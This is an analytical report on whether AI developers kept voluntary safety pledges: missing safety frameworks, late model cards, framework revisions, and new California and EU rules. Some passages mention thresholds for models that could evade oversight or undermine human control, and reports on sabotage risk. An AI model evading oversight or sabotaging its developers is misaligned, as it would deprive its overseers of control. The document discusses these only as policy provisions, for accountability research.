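The plainest broken promise was the one made in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Unlike the promises about reporting, it had a deadline, the French summit of February 2025. Sixteen companies originally made the promise, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty as having published a framework. Six have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Of the other two, IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

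*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports eight missing frameworks as of November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The missing frameworks include those of all three Chinese signatories. Six of the original sixteen companies had not published a framework that METR counts.

Inflection was one of the six. Its co-founder Reid Hoffman said in the UK government's press release about the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), that he looked forward to "discussing our safety framework" at the French summit.

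A company could publish a document and still not fulfil its pledge. On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen companies had not done everything they had promised. Among these it named Meta, which had published its framework sixteen days earlier, and xAI, which had published only a draft.

The six companies' frameworks are probably missing because the companies gave the work low priority and faced no penalty for skipping it. A race is a poor explanation, since none of the six was close to leading the industry, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had the most to lose by slowing down, all published frameworks well before the deadline.

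### Which explanations fit the promises

Google said any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". It has a fair argument on timing, because neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for publishing a report. The content of the card is harder to defend. Under the White House text, a report should include the results of adversarial tests and, where publishing them is responsible, of tests for dangerous capabilities. A short card that leaves out major results doesn't meet this standard until later reports provide them.

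Calling the model experimental is a weak defense for Google. The White House pledge covers "new significant model public releases", with no exception for early versions, and Google was offering the model widely to American college students. Google also could not plausibly claim that the model was behind the frontier, because it had just announced that the model led the rankings.

Google also changed its label for the March version, from experimental at launch to preview in the April card. In a later edition of the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google called it experimental again to distinguish it from a new preview dated 6 May. By then Google had replaced the March version but still hadn't published the full report that it had tied to general availability.

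If a company has to publish a full report only when a model becomes generally available, many models may never get one. For example, if a developer made only every third release generally available, two thirds of its releases would have no full report, even if millions of people used them.

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 fits the wording much better. The White House text that OpenAI signed covers only models ahead of the current industry frontier. GPT-4.1 was better at programming than some earlier OpenAI models, but that did not put it ahead of the whole industry, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available. The Seoul text is slightly broader, since the UK government defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones. GPT-4.1 probably fell outside that definition too.

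The White House text could be read more strictly. It names GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of currently released models, so "current" could mean July 2023. In that case, GPT-4.1 needed a report, as did nearly every major model of 2025. But the September 2023 version compares each new model with the company's "current most advanced model", which changes as the company releases more advanced models. OpenAI's reading is therefore more natural, though the stricter one would serve the public better.

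A company might also argue that an earlier card already covers a new model. Bankston worried that Google's plan for one full report per model family would leave out versions adapted for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. The White House text requires a report for each significant new release within its scope, so an older report is enough only if the new version is minor or not ahead of the industry.

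A short addendum to an earlier system card can deal with this problem. OpenAI's addendum *GPT-5.1*, for example, gives new results for the standard safety tests and adds tests of how the models respond to people who show signs of psychosis or become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. OpenAI could have published a similar addendum to the GPT-4o card when it released GPT-4.1.

xAI has the most room in the wording. It never signed the White House pledge, and its own framework makes publication optional. Its Seoul promise of public reporting has no date. So although xAI disclosed less than Google, it is easier to show that Google broke a promise.

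### What the compliance scores missed

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the most detailed study of the pledge, ranked OpenAI first and Google third. Google scored 77%, compared with an average of 53%. The study used evidence up to 31 December 2024. Within four months of that date, both companies had released models without a card.

No one could have foreseen these releases from the scores. The researchers divided the pledge into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a point if they found a public document showing that the company had done what it promised. A card published three weeks late earns the same point as one published on release day. They scored each company only on its flagship model, which leaves out models like GPT-4.1.

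All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which the researchers attribute to customer demand. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had carried out red-teaming that covered every type of risk named in the pledge. Even OpenAI did not get the points for reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%. They blame much of the disagreement on the pledge's vague wording.

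### Less time for testing

A company that published no card may still have run its tests, but other reports raised doubts about how thorough the tests were. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving its staff and outside groups days instead of months to test new models.

If the report is right, it is some of the best evidence in this period that competition directly affected safety work. Testers discover some dangerous abilities only after a long time with a model, and people under pressure to finish may stop at the first reassuring result. But test length is an imperfect measure of quality, and OpenAI was relying more on automated tests, which can do in hours what once took a team weeks. None of the pledges sets a minimum testing period, so shortening the tests does not break them.

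The shorter tests also differ from what happened in Intelligence Rising, where company teams put off safety work until the most advanced technology was close. OpenAI had apparently shortened its tests for ordinary releases, which came every few weeks.

### Whether the documents had improved by late 2026

The leading companies published fuller model cards after the spring of 2025. The *AI Transparency Atlas*, a review from December 2025, describes detailed sections on safety tests and severe risks in Google's documentation for Gemini 3, a clear change from the six-page document for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The review found the most extensive safety sections in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, which covers red-teaming by several outside organisations, biological risks and deception. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 focuses on which requests the model refuses and how well it resists attacks.

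In a review of 100 model cards, more than 90% had the technical sections the reviewers looked for, but fewer than half had many of the sections most important for safety. Frontier models can make up only a small part of such a sample, so these figures do not show that the leading developers' cards lacked those sections. The review also checked only whether a section existed, which is a much easier test to pass than whether its results support the company's conclusions.

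Nobody appears to have measured whether model cards now arrive sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety reports with models they released in February 2026, but two examples don't establish a trend, and new disclosure laws may have influenced publication more than the old pledges did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index and received a failing grade. The index grades a company's safety practices as a whole, so xAI could have published model cards promptly and still fallen.

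### Scoring the three predictions

| Case | Late safety | Say-do gap | Secret breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | Partial hit | Untested | Untested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial hit | Partial hit | Partial hit |
| GPT-4.1 | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Grok 4 and xAI's late framework | Partial hit | Partial hit | Untested |
| The six original signatories without a framework | Untested | Partial hit | Partial hit |

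The prediction that safety work would come late fits xAI best, because xAI set its limits for dangerous answers only after releasing Grok 4. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and deep research, the evidence shows only that the reports were late, and Google says it did the testing on time. Fully confirming the prediction would require a record of when each company started its tests.

In May 2025, however, Google announced in its post *Gemini 2.5* that it was "taking extra time" to run more safety tests and consult experts before widening access to Deep Think, a mode in which the model considers several hypotheses before it answers. Google made this decision only weeks after the criticism of its missing card, so the criticism may have had some effect.

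When xAI signed the Seoul pledge, Hendrycks said the commitments showed that the major AI companies agreed on basic safety standards. Fourteen months later, xAI launched its best model without a model card or a finished safety framework. OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a card is not a clear test of whether the company keeps its commitments, because OpenAI had said only that it regularly publishes cards for "new frontier AI systems", and it did not consider GPT-4.1 to be one.

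The games correctly predicted that some companies would break a safety promise without withdrawing it, but they wrongly predicted that the breach would be secret. Anyone could see on the day of its release that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, and METR keeps a public list of the companies without safety frameworks. A missing card could still conceal a more serious breach. The Seoul signatories also promised to assess a model's risks before releasing it, and without a card outsiders can't check whether a company did so.

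Several critics blamed competition. Bankston spoke of a "competitive rush to dominate the field", and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said that companies felt more pressure than before to be first. No company gave competition as its reason, so the lapses at Google and xAI count as only a partial hit for the general prediction. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4.1 does not count as even a partial hit, because OpenAI's promise probably did not apply to that model.

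The games also suggested that developers would be most likely to cut corners when the stakes were higher than they were for Google. Players did so most when they were about to deploy a technology that would decide the game and could lose everything by waiting. Google was releasing one of several models it put out that year. It said it had already finished its tests, so writing up the results first would have delayed the launch by a few weeks at most.

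## Commitments kept or tightened, and causes other than competition

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, although its tests had not shown that the model needed them. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies kept a burdensome promise despite having close competitors, so these cases count against the expectation that developers weaken their commitments once rivals get close.

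### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Anthropic decided to launch its next top model under its level 3 standard, even if it could not yet tell whether the model required it. In its report on the new protections, Anthropic says it wanted to have them ready before they were needed and expected to have to improve the first version.

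Claude Opus 4 then clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some tests related to biological weapons, and some outside testers said it performed differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic described the stronger protections as a precaution, but it also explained at the time that its policy required them for any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold. The company therefore kept a promise that put the burden of proof on itself rather than on its critics.

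The protection against misuse relies mainly on classifiers, AI models that screen questions and answers in real time. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to require a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes block legitimate questions, and it offered exemptions to vetted customers. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave its systems. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte file, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under its older standard, according to the system card for the two models, so only Opus 4 needed the extra computing.

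ChatGPT agent can carry out tasks such as booking travel and building spreadsheets. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI launched it amid growing competition to build such tools. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as "High" and activate the matching safeguards. For the first time, OpenAI argued that a product was safe because of its safeguards rather than because it lacked dangerous abilities. OpenAI made the same decision about GPT-5's reasoning model in August, which extended the burden of those safeguards to its flagship.

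The general prediction was wrong in both cases. The cost-shifting prediction was also wrong, because each company paid for its own safeguards. OpenAI did so even though its competitor clause might have given it an excuse not to, since xAI had launched Grok 4 about a week earlier.

The prediction that safety work would come late was wrong about Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic described its plans for them seven months before the launch, and outside researchers joined an earlier testing programme in 2024.

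Neither case tests the no-delay prediction, because the safeguards were ready and the companies could release their products without breaking a promise. If the classifiers had failed their final tests in May 2025, Anthropic would have had to choose between waiting and releasing Claude Opus 4 with the concern unresolved.

### Models that OpenAI and Anthropic held back

On 11 July 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would postpone an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to run more safety tests. OpenAI had planned to release it the following week but released it on 5 August, about three weeks late. Caution makes particular sense for such a model because a company can't recall it. The Chinese developer Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day of Altman's announcement, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its own. If safety was the main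 reason for the delay, the version of the no-delay prediction that covers today's models was wrong in this case.

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models is a clearer case of the games' predictions being wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so the company had not promised to restrict the release. It gave up sales to everyone else, although a restricted release costs less than a complete delay because the selected organisations can still become paying customers.

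These decisions show that developers will sometimes hold back a finished model for safety reasons. They are much weaker evidence of what developers would do with RTAI, where a company would lose far more by waiting. A company that restricts a model's release can also keep using it to develop the next one, so the restriction may hardly slow its progress toward more advanced AI. Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using a model this way addresses the problem directly, but involves only a small sacrifice.

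### Revisions that tightened more than they loosened

By Zhu's count, Google DeepMind's version 3.1, from April 2026, strengthened ten existing commitments, weakened six and added eleven. The main addition is a set of lower thresholds that apply before a model could cause severe harm. One covers models that could help people with modest resources carry out a chemical or biological attack causing "significant but not severe" harm. Another covers models that can understand their own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. When a model reaches that level, Google will periodically assess the danger, including from using the model inside the company.

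Google also raised the security it recommends for models that could help with weapons, hacking or manipulation. The new standard adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The change may have required little new work, because Google says its actual security often exceeds the recommended level.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, calls the revision a meaningful improvement, but complains that Google does not explain the difference between significant and severe harm or say who can block a release. This was the only version Google published without a press release. If the company had mainly wanted to look responsible, it would have had more reason to advertise this revision than the previous one, which mostly weakened the framework.

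Even that previous revision tightened Google's commitments in a notable way. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google was expanding the risks it covered, partly by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. A company that simply weakened its commitments whenever its rivals did would not have added that threshold.

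Meta's revision of 7 April 2026 is harder to classify, because it weakened almost as many existing commitments as it strengthened but added 57 new ones. Most of the additions in Meta's changelog concern oversight and disclosure. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises to publish a safety report for each widely released frontier model, to describe how its models should behave and test whether they do, and to protect employees who report violations. Meta also added loss of control over AI as a category of risk.

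The most important tightening is in Meta's thresholds, which used to depend mainly on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and now depend on whether it would "substantially contribute to" one. Meta can therefore no longer classify a model as less dangerous on the grounds that a rival's model could do the same damage. It gave up this exception while spending billions of dollars to keep pace with rivals, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

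In the same revision, Meta changed its rule for models at the critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". It also specified that its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who leads the team that builds the models, must approve releases. Meta called the new framework "more rigorous", which is fair overall but not for these two provisions.

Both revisions count against the general prediction, Google's more clearly than Meta's. Someone who expects competition to erode safety could reply that companies are replacing demanding commitments with easier ones, such as new commitments to publish reports. This describes Anthropic's version 3.0 quite well, but it doesn't explain why Meta adopted a threshold that could delay its own releases.

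### What California and the European Union require

SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU code of practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. As Zhu describes these duties, neither set of rules prevents a company from weakening a commitment as long as it explains the change.

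The effect on the frameworks is easy to see. Google and Meta now promise, in nearly the same words, to review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to believe the framework's adequacy or their adherence to it has been "materially undermined". They are unlikely to have chosen those words independently. Meta also promises to justify each change to its framework. The framework now covers any model trained with at least 10^26 calculations, the same figure that SB 53 uses to define a frontier model.

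Anthropic and OpenAI put most of their legal duties in separate documents. Anthropic's first compliance framework dates from 19 December 2025 and was revised in March 2026. The GovAI reviewer doubts that the separation was necessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep a single framework. Separate documents can make promises harder to track. Anthropic moved its security audit commitments out of its main policy in version 3.0, and Zhu found that the company's account of the revision didn't say where they had gone. In the old text, Anthropic expected to have red-teamers "renowned" in their industry test its security. In the closest passage of the compliance framework, Anthropic says only that it regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed.

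The new rules also led some companies to promise less. Microsoft went from discussing its framework every six months to once a year, which it described in its changelog as an adjustment "to align with regulatory obligations". xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with criteria for accepting "systemic risk", the term the EU code uses. A company whose voluntary promise was stricter than the law may lower it to the legal minimum. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has another reason to avoid precise promises.

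Disclosure did not improve after SB 53 took effect. Among the revisions for which companies published accounts, on the strict reading, those accounts omitted about 60% of material changes in the three revisions before 2026 and about 67% in the five after. With so few revisions, the increase may be due to chance. xAI gave no account of its June 2026 revision. The law does not define a material modification, so xAI may have decided that none of its changes qualified.

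### Competition and four other causes

| Cause | Changes it would lead one to expect |
|---|---|
| Competition | Weaker versions of the most expensive promises, especially those that rivals have not made |
| Learning from use | Changes to rules that the company has already applied, some stricter and some looser |
| Tests without clear answers | Judgement in place of fixed thresholds, mainly where tests are inconclusive |
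| Political climate | Weakening at American companies from 2025, with less of it earlier and elsewhere |
| New laws | More reporting and oversight, similar wording across companies, and dates close to legal deadlines |

The evidence for competition as a cause is strongest where companies named it, in the competitor clauses and in the reasons for version 3.0. Competition can also lead companies to strengthen their commitments. Anthropic hoped that its first policy would start a "race to the top", and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months and that some companies later built classifiers like its own. Anthropic has an interest in giving this account, and the Seoul pledge gave other companies a separate reason to write frameworks, although OpenAI's first one came before the pledge.

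The best evidence that developers revised their policies after learning from use comes from Anthropic's October 2024 revision. Anthropic had reviewed its first year under the policy and found a few shortfalls, including the late tests. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy with better ones, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring it to update the policy first. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track its own compliance, so experience gave it reasons to both loosen and tighten the policy. But these shortfalls can't explain all 47 weakenings in that revision. One softened a promise to pause that Anthropic had never had to carry out, so the company could not have learned from using it. OpenAI also credited "lessons from the field" for its April 2025 revision, but only in general terms.

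Companies loosened some thresholds because tests were inconclusive, but inconclusive tests also led them to be more careful. Both Anthropic and OpenAI activated safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a danger. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by later, clearly more capable models, because it was finding it hard to show that its models were below its threshold for automated AI research. It kept that promise on 10 February 2026 with a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Two weeks later, it cited inconclusive tests as one reason for giving up most of its promise to pause.

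The same uncertainty therefore led Anthropic to keep some commitments and abandon another, probably because the commitments differ in how much they would hurt the company. A report takes staff time and classifiers take some computing power, but a long pause could make a company lose its place among the leaders. That risk depends on what rivals do, so competition remains part of the explanation even when a company truthfully says that its tests were unclear.

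The political explanation fits less well. Anthropic cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" in February 2026, but most of the changes in its October 2024 revision, before the presidential election, had already weakened its commitments. The South Korean company Naver weakened 11 of the 15 existing commitments it changed in July 2026. One change dropped a goal of evaluating its systems every quarter, and sooner if their performance rose sixfold. American politics is an unlikely reason for Naver's changes. It more plausibly explains why Anthropic stopped expecting governments to support a coordinated pause than why several companies loosened the details of their tests.

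New laws explain many of the additions in 2026 and a few of the weakenings. SB 53 is a poor explanation for the earlier weakenings, though, because it became law only in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's revision and almost a year after Anthropic's version 2.0. In November 2025, METR published a template that marks which parts of a framework come from the EU code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. Sorting Meta's 57 additions with this template would give an estimate of how many were voluntary.

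### Revision dates and model launches

Critics have often pointed out how close in time a revision was to a launch. The table lists Zhu's counts of changes, along with some releases near each revision.

| Revision | Weakened / strengthened / added | Releases near it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 October 2024 | 47 / 10 / 22 | OpenAI's o1-preview, 33 days earlier; an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 days later |
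| OpenAI 2, 15 April 2025 | 30 / 2 / 10 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 days earlier; GPT-4.1, 1 day earlier; o3 and o4-mini, 1 day later |
| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Not counted | OpenAI's o3, 28 days earlier; Claude Opus 4, 8 days later |
| xAI, 20 August 2025 | 17 / 10 / 7 | GPT-5, 13 days earlier; xAI's coding model, about a week later |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, 22 September 2025 | 17 / 7 / 8 | GPT-5, 46 days earlier; Gemini 3, 57 days later |
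| Anthropic 3.0, 24 February 2026 | 56 / 4 / 26 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, earlier that month |
| Meta 2, 7 April 2026 | 11 / 13 / 57 | Claude Mythos Preview, the same day; Muse Spark, 1 day later |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, 17 April 2026 | 6 / 10 / 11 | Meta's Muse Spark, 9 days earlier |

A rough calculation gives an idea of how often a revision would fall close to a rival's release by chance. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and each of the five companies releases six notable models a year at random times. The chance that a given date falls within eight days of at least one rival's release is:

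1 − e^(−24 × 17/365) ≈ 67%

The corresponding chance for the developer's own six releases is only about 24%, so chance alone would put about two of the eight revisions in the table within about eight days of one of its launches, but five were that close. This makes a connection more likely, although the release rates are only assumptions. The connection could be innocent, since a company has to settle which rules apply to a model before releasing it.

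The publication date is also weak evidence of when a company made its decision. OpenAI probably did not write a long framework overnight in response to GPT-4.1, but it knew its own launch schedule in advance. Anthropic's staff were reading early discussions of a new approach more than a year before version 3.0 appeared. A rival's release in the final weeks could have affected the wording or timing of such a revision, but it could hardly have prompted the original idea.

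Dates are more informative when many companies act together. Eight of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection published or revised a framework between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the French summit that served as the Seoul deadline. xAI issued a new version of its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. The new version strengthened three existing commitments, weakened one and added five. No rival's launch produced a comparable cluster, which suggests that deadlines affect the timing of publication more than individual launches do.

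Meta probably did not need to change its rules to release Muse Spark, although the timing of the revision looks suspicious. Meta found elevated risks in the model before adding safeguards, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The old framework also allowed Meta to release such a model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. That framework might not even have applied to Muse Spark, because it covered only models that exceeded the most advanced ones available. The new one covers models that are more dangerous than Meta's own earlier ones, so the revision probably increased what Meta had to do before the launch.

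OpenAI's revision is more open to suspicion because the company removed persuasion from its framework the day before it released o3. Without a persuasion score for o3 under the old rules, nobody outside the company can tell whether that category would have delayed the model's release. The same problem arises with Anthropic's security standard, which the company narrowed in May 2025.
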